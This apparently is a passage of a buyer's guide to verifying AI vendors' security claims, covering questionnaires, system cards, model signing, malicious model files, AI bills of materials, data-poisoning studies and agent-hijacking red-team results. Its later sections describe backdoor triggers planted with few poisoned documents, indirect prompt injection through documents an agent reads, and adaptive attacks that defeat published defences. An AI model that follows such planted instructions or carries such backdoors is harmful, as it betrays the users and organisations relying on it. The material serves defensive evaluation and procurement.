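Private buyers can still use the form. A supplier that sells to the government may have a signed copy, and if it does but refuses to show it, it should be able to explain why. A buyer of AI products should attach the six AI tasks to the form, name the model as well as the product, and require the supplier to say which practices the model's developer carries out. Lipner notes that any mature security programme produces records as it runs, so asking for a few should not burden the supplier much.

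### The questionnaires that buyers send

Most enterprise buyers send questionnaires, which are more detailed than the federal form and are usually not signed by an executive. A vendor can prepare its answers to a standard questionnaire once and give them to many customers. Several standard questionnaires now have sections on AI.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has written a questionnaire specifically for AI, the AI-CAIQ. The current version has 320 questions, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). They are used to assess a vendor against the Alliance's 247 controls, 13 of which concern model security, including protecting weights and defending against poisoning and prompt injection. A vendor can publish its answers in the Alliance's public registry and then seek a certificate from an outside auditor.

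Universities have their own questionnaire, HECVAT, which college technology staff have developed since 2016. EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced new questions on AI and privacy. According to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, the current version is 4.1.6, and colleges and their vendors can use it for free.

Banks and hospitals often use the SIG, a questionnaire from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. According to the website State of AI, the 2026 versions range from 128 to 1,936 questions, with a section on AI governance. Much of that section concerns fairness, transparency and regulation, so a vendor can do well on it and still have weak security. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, has offered a tool for assessing generative AI vendors since 2024.

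None of these questionnaires follows the AI development profile task by task, so a buyer who cares about NIST's tasks has to match the questions to them. The table does this for four questions. The first three come from HECVAT. Their plain-English wording is from HECVAT Pro, an unofficial guide for vendors (*ML Data Environment Separation*, *ML Training Data Access Control* and *ML Model Defense Mechanisms*). The fourth is from *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data* in P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks.

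| Question | Nearest NIST task | What a short answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do you keep training data separate from customers' live data? (HECVAT Pro) | PO.5.1, separate environments | Whether the vendor later copies customers' data into the training set |
| Do you control who can see and use your training data? (HECVAT Pro) | PS.1.2, protecting data | How many people have access, and whether anyone would notice an altered file |
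| Have you built defences against inputs designed to trick the model? (HECVAT Pro) | PW.3.3, adversarial samples | Which attacks the vendor tried, and how often they still work |
| "How do you track the provenance of your AI models and data?" (P-SSCRM) | PW.3.2 for data, PW.4.4 for acquired models | What share of the data has no known origin |

A vendor can answer the first three questions with "yes", and most vendors that want the sale will find an interpretation that makes "yes" true. For example, adding a few hundred hostile prompts to the training data counts as a defence, even if a weak one. The provenance question works better because the vendor has to describe its process. A vendor without one must either admit that or invent one, and the buyer can often expose an invented process by asking who runs it and where the records are.

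Some questions are about paperwork more than security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) includes the sample question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A vendor can answer yes even if the review is a quick reread that changes nothing. The AI-CAIQ has a section for justifying answers and providing evidence, and a buyer should be wary of a vendor that leaves it blank.

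Vendors also cite the Alliance's comparison with NIST documents, which is easy to misread because it covers the AI Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile, but not the SSDF or its AI profile, SP 800-218A. A completed AI-CAIQ is therefore not evidence of following SP 800-218A. Even for the two documents covered, Bregkou reports that only 18 of the 247 controls have a full counterpart in NIST's text, while 110 have none. She explains that these documents are about managing risk and leave matters such as data-centre security to other publications.

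A harder problem is that the vendor often cannot know the answer. If the insurer asks the seller of its contract tool who can alter the training data, the honest answer is usually that the model's developer decides. A salesperson under pressure to complete the form may instead write "access is restricted" after reading something similar on the developer's website. The Alliance's guidelines assign controls to different roles, including the model provider, the application provider and the customer. Buyers can similarly add a questionnaire column for who carries out each practice and how the vendor knows.

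### What system cards report and omit

A developer's system card is often the best public account of the model itself available to a buyer. Two cards from 2025 give an idea of what to expect, though newer models have replaced the ones they describe.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reports tests of the model's resistance to prompt injection, including attacks by outside testers. It also briefly describes protecting model weights through access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and limits on outgoing data. These measures correspond quite well to PS.1.3 and PO.5.3, but a reader cannot tell how strict they are because the card omits details such as the number of people with access. On training data, the card gives only broad categories, such as public internet material, data from partners, and data that users and human trainers provide.

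Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) is similar in this respect. It reports tests of prompt injection with and without extra safeguards, and describes the training data by category. Anthropic's separate report on the protections it introduced with Opus 4 says more about security. It describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Such limits are a sensible precaution because the weights file is very large, so a thief would need a long time to copy it out. Specific controls like these are much more useful to a buyer than a general promise to protect weights, because an auditor could check them.

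Both companies devote most of their cards to whether the model might behave badly or help somebody do harm, such as by giving advice on biological weapons, which is a separate question from whether the developer built the model securely. Neither card gives a source-by-source record of the training data (PW.3.2) or enough detail on poisoning checks for a buyer to judge them (PW.3.1). Developers have some good reasons to withhold such details. A detailed account of defences would help attackers, and a list of data sources would help competitors and people considering a lawsuit. A large customer can sometimes get more under a confidentiality agreement, so it is worth asking.

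A system card describes a model, not the product a vendor builds on it. The product may have different filters, extra access or further fine-tuning, so a buyer should check that the card covers the exact model version in the product, then ask the vendor what it changed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The researchers, from Stanford and other universities, used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model's properties, and what happens after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

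The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Among the developers whose models enterprise buyers are most likely to encounter, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. A system card that contains nothing useful about data therefore reflects a problem across most of the industry.

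The average was 58 in 2024. Some of the fall reflects less openness, but Wan and colleagues also made the indicators more demanding and added companies that scored poorly, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

More importantly for security, the index gives credit for disclosure, not for good practice. A developer that disclosed weak protection for its weights could earn the same point as one with excellent protection. IBM's score of 95 means that a buyer can find out a lot about its model, but the buyer still has to read what IBM disclosed and decide whether it is good enough. A low score means that the buyer will have to get more of its information through private questions and the contract, but it does not show that the company is careless.

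### When a false statement creates liability

CISA warns on its secure software development attestation form that wilfully false answers may break 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the criminal law on false statements to the US government. Tim Mackey of the software security company Synopsys told Security Magazine, in *The CISA releases a secure software development attestation form*, that any producer tempted to answer "yes" to everything should reconsider.

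The False Claims Act is probably the greater worry for most suppliers. It applies when a company knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without asking anyone may not be able to plead ignorance. The government can recover three times its losses plus penalties. Employees, who are often the only people who know that a statement is false, can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

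In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case of this kind. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies sequencing systems with vulnerable software and had no adequate programme for finding and fixing the flaws. It also alleged that the company falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards, including NIST's. A former Illumina manager brought the case and received $1.9 million. No court found Illumina liable.

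The government argued that Illumina's false statement about how it developed its software was enough to make the claims false, whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. An AI supplier that tells an agency it is "aligned with NIST" but has done none of the work is taking a similar risk, although the vagueness of the phrase gives it a better defence. Fear of liability is probably one reason suppliers avoid more specific statements.

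None of these federal laws protects an insurer that relied on a vendor's false questionnaire. The insurer would have to sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract, and if the contract excludes everything the parties said before signing, the questionnaire may be of little use in that suit. The simplest solution is to make the answers part of the contract.

When answers do have legal force, a company can lose its insurance over a disputed one. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had stated in its cyber insurance application that it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers said it had discovered after a ransomware attack that the company used it only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

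### How accurate are the answers?

No published study appears to compare vendors' answers to AI security questionnaires with what an inspector found at the same companies, so nobody can say what share of "yes" answers are true. Such a study would be difficult because vendors have little reason to let researchers in and the AI questionnaires are new. The AI-CAIQ, for example, dates only from 2025.

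The closest evidence comes from cyber insurance. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaires with their later insurance claims, and found that companies reporting certain protections were less likely to have a successful attack. This suggests that the answers are somewhat informative. But insurance applicants have a strong reason to be truthful, since a false answer can void the policy, and the questions covered ordinary measures that a technician can confirm in minutes. A vendor answering a customer's questions about data poisoning is under less pressure to be truthful, and the subject is less familiar.

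Some wrong answers are honest mistakes, but a mistake about who can change the weights is as dangerous to the buyer as a lie. The person filling in the form may work in sales and copy last year's answers, or a practice may have lapsed since someone last checked. Many vendors also use software that drafts answers from old ones, so a mistake can spread to hundreds of customers.

A vendor's "no" is usually more believable than its "yes", because a vendor has little to gain from inventing a weakness. A buyer should be more worried by a questionnaire with 320 favourable answers than by one with 290 and a frank explanation of the rest. The buyer can pick the few favourable answers that matter most and ask for the record behind each. A well-run vendor should be able to produce these records within a day or two.

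## What files and records can prove: signatures, bills of materials and data provenance

Anyone with a copy of a model file can check some facts about it without relying on the vendor's account. A short calculation can show whether the file is identical to the one its developer released, and a scanner can look for malicious code inside it. Lists of components and training data are the supplier's own statements, but they can be specific enough for a buyer to compare them with the product.

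### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character hash for any file, whether it is a one-page letter or 100 gigabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. So if the hash of a vendor's download matches the one the developer published, the vendor has the right file.

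An attacker who can replace the model on a download page can probably also replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this. The developer creates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. An attacker who controls the download page but lacks the private key cannot validly sign the altered file.

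Most models consist of several files, so it helps to sign them together. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard format for doing so. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The developer's signing program computes a hash for each file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.
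2. The program lists all the files with their hashes.
3. It signs the whole list with the private key and saves the list and signature in a separate file beside the model.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature with the public key. If the check succeeds, nobody has altered the list since the developer signed it.
5. The recipient's program recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list. A changed file fails this check.

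The recipient also has to know whose signature to expect. Developers can sign with Sigstore, a service that lets them log in to an existing account instead of guarding a long-lived key. The recipient then enters the identity it expects, as in the sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. An impostor could open an account with a similar name and produce a valid signature with it. A vendor should therefore get the expected identity from somewhere other than the download page, such as its contract with the developer.

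Many vendors fine-tune or compress a model before selling it, so the weights in their product will not match the developer's hashes. The vendor can check the original, make its changes and then sign the result. The insurer could ask for the log of the vendor's check on the original (part of NIST's task PW.4.4) and the vendor's signature on the version it runs. The insurer would still have to trust the vendor's account of the changes made in between. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, proposes to reduce this reliance on trust with signed claims about each change to a model. Recipients would decide which claims to trust.

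Even a complete chain of signatures shows only who released each version and that nobody has changed it since. A developer can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, and a criminal can sign malware.

### Malicious files and the scanners that look for them

Pickle, a long-established Python format, is one of the file formats that can run code when opened, because it stores instructions for rebuilding a model and an attacker can add more. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

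Malicious files seem to be rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, runs each model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those. Ali and Case describe two of them as real-world malware. One was disguised as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model, and gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners detected it. The file was about 10 kilobytes, although the weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, so checking the file size would have exposed it.

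Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners, which inspect files without executing them. The table gives the results for the 41 malicious models and a separate test set that other researchers assembled.

| Scanner | Detected, of the 41 | Detected, of 84 malicious test files | False alarms, of 252 harmless test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
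| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

The first column is biased toward ModelShield because ModelShield found those 41 files itself. It missed 37 files in the test set, 23 of which ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Fickling did well on the 41 but could not read the packaging of most files in the test set. A vendor's statement that it "scanned the model" therefore means little unless the vendor names the tool, the version and the file format.

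False alarms are a serious problem when real attacks are so rare. On a subset of 10,000 models, the four older scanners together flagged 565. Ali and Case confirmed only eight of these as malicious, about 70 false alarms for each real one. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless models. They also inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that every one was harmless. Most were image-recognition models using an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. A security team checking this many false alarms may well start to ignore them.

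Qin and colleagues built a scanner that works out what a pickle file would do and uses a language model to assess whether that behaviour is suspicious. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is promising, but they assembled the test set themselves, partly from files on which the older scanners had failed, so the comparison with those scanners favours their tool.

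The simplest solution for a buyer is to ask for models in a data-only format, which is designed so that loading the weights cannot run an attacker's instructions. The vendor would still have to check any scripts that came with the model, and neither the format nor the scanners would help with a backdoor the model learned in training.

### Bills of materials and build records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. For software in general, the current official guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and agencies from several other countries published on July 29, 2026. It replaces an earlier list from the US Department of Commerce.

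The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published a list of additional minimum elements for AI bills of materials in May. Its seven groups of entries cover the bill itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, the bill should give the name, version, producer and hash, explain how the producer trained it, and name any earlier model it derives from. For each dataset, it should describe the source, the method of collection, later processing and whether the data is sensitive. The list is voluntary, and the working group expects to revise it.

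Suppliers usually write these bills of materials in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX, so that buyers' software can read them. CycloneDX, from OWASP, lists a model as a component alongside code libraries. *Minimum Elements*, one developer's mapping, gives models the component type "machine-learning-model" and datasets the type "data", and puts training details in an attached model card. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had separate sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. The format matters less to a buyer than whether the supplier has filled in the fields.

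A bill of materials is most useful when somebody discovers a problem. Suppose researchers report that an attacker has tampered with a popular open model. If the insurer has bills of materials for all its AI products, it can search them for the model's name and hash and know within minutes which products to investigate. Otherwise it has to write to every vendor and wait for replies. The G7 group points out that a bill does little for security by itself and that organisations need to connect it to tools that track vulnerabilities.

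Most entries in a bill of materials are still declarations by the supplier. A buyer with the model file can check its hash, but has no similar way to check an entry such as "public web pages, filtered for quality", or to notice that the supplier left out a dataset. A signature on the bill establishes who wrote it, which at least makes it harder to disown later. The G7 group considered an entry for how much a system can decide and do by itself, but did not include one. The entry on data flows should list the outside services a product connects to, which gives a buyer some idea of what the system can do by itself, but it is easier to ask the vendor.

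A bill of materials lists a product's components but does not establish that the supplier made the product from them. Build provenance is a signed record of how a particular file was made: the source code, the system that built it, the steps that system ran and the hash of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, grades these records. At the lowest build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to sign it, and at the third, that service must also have strong protections against tampering, including by the developer's own staff. Version 1.2 adds requirements for the source code itself. The same approach can apply to AI if a training run is treated as a build. An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, but repeating a large training run would be very expensive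 and would probably not produce exactly the same weights, so the buyer has to trust the system that signed the record.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

One purpose of data provenance records is to help defend against data poisoning. How much they can help depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

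In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. In the main comparison, they gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

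Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. In smaller experiments, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and taught others during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

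The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is not very useful to most attackers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that commercial developers use to make models helpful and safe. More training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

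In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They planted a backdoor that made the models run an attacker's command, and it survived all the later training on clean data. In the largest model, one trigger worked on 92.7% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. That attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. In a single run with a different trigger, the success rate by the same measure fell from 20% to 1.4% when they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but there is no evidence yet that so few could reliably plant a dangerous action.

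An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work through comments on public web pages, using simulations to avoid harming real sites. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the kind of filters developers use. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

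Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect after further training. The two studies planted very different behaviours (Graf and colleagues made models favour one company over another), and all the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. It would be unwise to assume that a large model's size makes it either safe or especially vulnerable.

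### What data provenance records can establish

A developer may record the web address, collection date and hash of every document it trains on. If an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents on real websites, the records for all 250 will be accurate and the hashes will match, but the model will still be poisoned.

Spot checks would not help much either. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training documents were all about as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Automatic filters can check everything and should catch crude gibberish. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences of this type, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. The paper suggests that developers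 also examine the trained model.

Provenance records help a developer trace affected models afterwards, and they also help limit who can contribute data. A developer that trains only on text from named publishers takes data from fewer unknown contributors than one that uses whatever a web crawler finds. But few developers of large models could do without the open web, and for much of their data, "a web crawl" may be the most precise origin they can give.

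Fine-tuning data is easier to document than the original training data because there is much less of it. If the vendor of the insurer's contract tool fine-tuned its model on ten thousand legal questions, it should be able to say who wrote each one and who checked the answers. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a small number of bad examples had much the same effect whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples, which suggests that these records are worth the effort. A buyer can reasonably expect a complete record of the fine-tuning data, even if it has to accept a rough one for the original training.

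### When the buyer has no file

Many buyers and vendors use a model only through its developer's online service. They send text and get text back, so they have no model file to hash or scan. Under the G7 group's guidance, anyone who prepares a bill of materials without access to the model file should enter the hash as "unknown". Even if the developer publishes a signed hash, a customer cannot tell from the answers whether the service is running that file.

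The vendor can still offer some useful evidence. It can provide a full bill of materials for its own part of the product and list the outside model as a service. Where the developer offers a fixed, dated version of the model, the vendor can use that instead of a name that always points to the latest release. It can also log which version handled each request, so that the insurer can check whether a change in the tool's behaviour coincided with a change of model. These logs depend on the developer labelling its versions honestly.

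The insurer could also run its own check by putting the same 200 contracts through the tool every week and comparing the results. Language models often vary their answers slightly, so a few differences would mean little, but a sudden change in which clauses the tool flags would be a good reason to ask the vendor what it had changed. This check would not detect a backdoor, because the insurer doesn't know the trigger.

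Stronger proof is possible in principle, because some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, and a developer could extend this to include the hash of the weights. The customer would then have to trust the chip maker and the design of the system, but not the developer's word about which file was running. Until a supplier offers this, a buyer that needs to check the file could choose a product built on an open model and run it on its own computers or in its own cloud account. It would then have to protect and update the model itself, and for many buyers that would be a bigger risk than an unverified hash.

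## What security tests and red-teaming show

Someone has to attack the insurer's contract tool to find out whether it will follow an instruction hidden in a draft contract, because a hash or a bill of materials can't show this. Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate can be 11% in one test and 81% in another for the same model, so a buyer needs details of the test to interpret the number.

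### What NIST asks for

The PW.8 tasks in the AI development profile let the developer choose its tests, and the options include penetration testing and red-teaming (Booth et al.). The developer should record every problem and recommended fix in the system where its engineers track their work. A buyer can ask to see some of those entries, which are harder to invent than a summary. Like the rest of the profile, PW.8 has no pass mark, so a developer that tried only 20 hostile prompts could say it had done the testing.

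Booth and colleagues link PW.8.2 to Measure 2.7 of the AI Risk Management Framework, under which an organisation evaluates and documents its system's security and resilience. For this evaluation, NIST's suggestions in the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) include red-teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning and attempts to copy the model, and checking that fine-tuning has not weakened the safeguards. NIST also says that the quality of red-teaming depends on the testers' background and expertise, and advises organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

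Testers can use NIST's attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) to decide what to attack. The 2025 edition divides attacks on generative AI into supply-chain attacks, direct prompting, in which the attacker types the prompt, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text that the system will read. It also sorts attacks by aim. In the insurer's case, an attacker might want to stop the tool from working (availability), make it overlook a clause (integrity), extract other customers' contracts (privacy) or get it to produce material that its safeguards should block (misuse). A vendor could put the attack types and aims in a grid and mark the combinations it has tested, so that the insurer can also see which ones it hasn't, which is at least as useful to know.

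### Penetration tests, benchmarks and red-teaming

Vendors use the term "security testing" for several activities with different purposes. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the software around the model. They might change the customer number in a web address to see whether another customer could open the insurer's files, or look for an administrator's page with a default password. Security firms have done this for decades and are good at it. But a vendor can pass an excellent penetration test even if nobody has tried to mislead the model.

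A benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that testers run against a model automatically. It is cheap to run, and using the same attacks each time allows a fair comparison between two versions of a product, so it suits the automated retesting that NIST suggests. But once a benchmark is public, a developer can train its model on those attacks, deliberately or not. Real attackers also have no reason to use only the attacks in the benchmark.

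In adaptive red-teaming, the attackers study the product and change their approach whenever an attempt fails. They may be people, AI models or both. Of the three, this is the closest to what a determined criminal would do, but it is expensive, and the result depends heavily on the attackers' skill. It is also hard to repeat exactly. If a second team has less success than the first, the product may have improved or the second team may have been less skilled.

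Some vendors say they have done "red-teaming" when they have only run a benchmark. A buyer can check by asking what the testers changed after their first attacks failed.

### The arithmetic of an attack success rate

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the chances of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is therefore:

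1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts is about 63%, because (0.99)^100 is about 0.37. The table gives this chance for some other combinations of success rate and number of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
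| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A vendor might describe a 1% attack success rate as "99% protection". That would be excellent for a spam filter, because a little spam does little harm. But if a single success sends a confidential contract to a stranger, the number of attempts matters as much as the rate. A rival who can upload a thousand documents through a public web form is much more likely to succeed than one who can email the insurer one document each quarter. The vendor can limit attempts by blocking accounts that keep sending suspicious documents, so a buyer should also ask whether it does.

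A test in which every attack fails also needs careful interpretation. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since (0.99)^300 is about 0.05. Seeing 300 failures therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% level of confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. A vendor that reports no successes in 300 attempts may still have a product that an attacker with 100 tries would probably breach.

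These estimates assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half of a product's features resist every attack and the other half give way 2% of the time, the average success rate is 1%. Using that average in the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. That is too high for an attacker who picks one feature at random and keeps attacking it, whose chance is 43%, and too low for one who knows which features are weak, whose chance is 87%.

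Attackers also learn from their failures, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. Testers may count 300 rewordings of the same idea as 300 attempts, but if the model rejects one, it will probably reject the rest, and the testers will have learned little more than they would have from a handful. Even with varied attacks, the 1% limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and no formula gives the probability that somebody will think of a new kind next month.

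### What happened when attackers adapted

The result of a security test can depend heavily on the attacker, as an experiment from January 2025 illustrates. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent encounters data containing an attacker's instructions while working on a legitimate task. A hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

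The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this particular model, and tested them on other office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, which showed that the attackers had not simply found tricks for the tasks they practised on. Their attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

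CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had been independent and had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%. It was lower because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and repetition helps little with a task that the agent almost never completes. The average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. A buyer should ask for the success rate on each task and look first at the tasks that would harm it most.

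The study covered a single model, now long out of date, in a simulated office. A much larger test followed in March and April 2025, when the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which model they were facing. They tried to make an agent break a stated rule, for example by revealing a patient's records to someone else. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. They found successful attacks on every model for every type of rule.

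Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, yet Zou and colleagues give an average of 12.7%. Much of the difference presumably arises because they divide successes by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but a vendor could make its system look more secure by quoting only the lower one.

The route of attack made a bigger difference. Direct attacks, in which the participant typed to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks, through material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The insurer's tool mainly reads documents written by other companies' lawyers, so the indirect rates are the relevant ones. A vendor that tested only direct attacks would have missed most of the problem.

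Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. Because these attacks had already worked at least once, the rates are a better measure of how easily attackers can reuse a good attack than of an ordinary attacker's chances. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

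A later competition had similar results with newer models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, which is the more useful finding for buyers because it means their choice of model makes a large difference to the risk.

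Developers often respond to such attacks by adding defences around or inside the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence using automated search, models trained to attack, and human red-teamers. They checked the successful attacks by hand. The table groups the defences by how they work.

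| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that tell the model what to trust or avoid | 3 | Over 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% for one; 100% for the others |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Over 90% for three; 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

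Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers because they tested some defences differently. Comparing each defence with its own earlier results is more informative. One defence had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers reached 96% in the same simulated settings. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. AI models have become much more capable since October 2025, so automated attackers may have narrowed that gap.

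Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and some of their automated attacks received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outside criminal would rarely see. A fixed benchmark better represents a fraudster who sends the same malicious invoice to ten thousand companies. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. A good benchmark score is therefore some evidence of protection against mass attacks, but very weak evidence of protection against someone who has chosen a specific company and is willing to spend a week attacking it. Buyers have to decide which kind of attacker they mainly fear, and a company with valuable secrets should probably plan for both.

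### Robustness figures in the system cards of 2026

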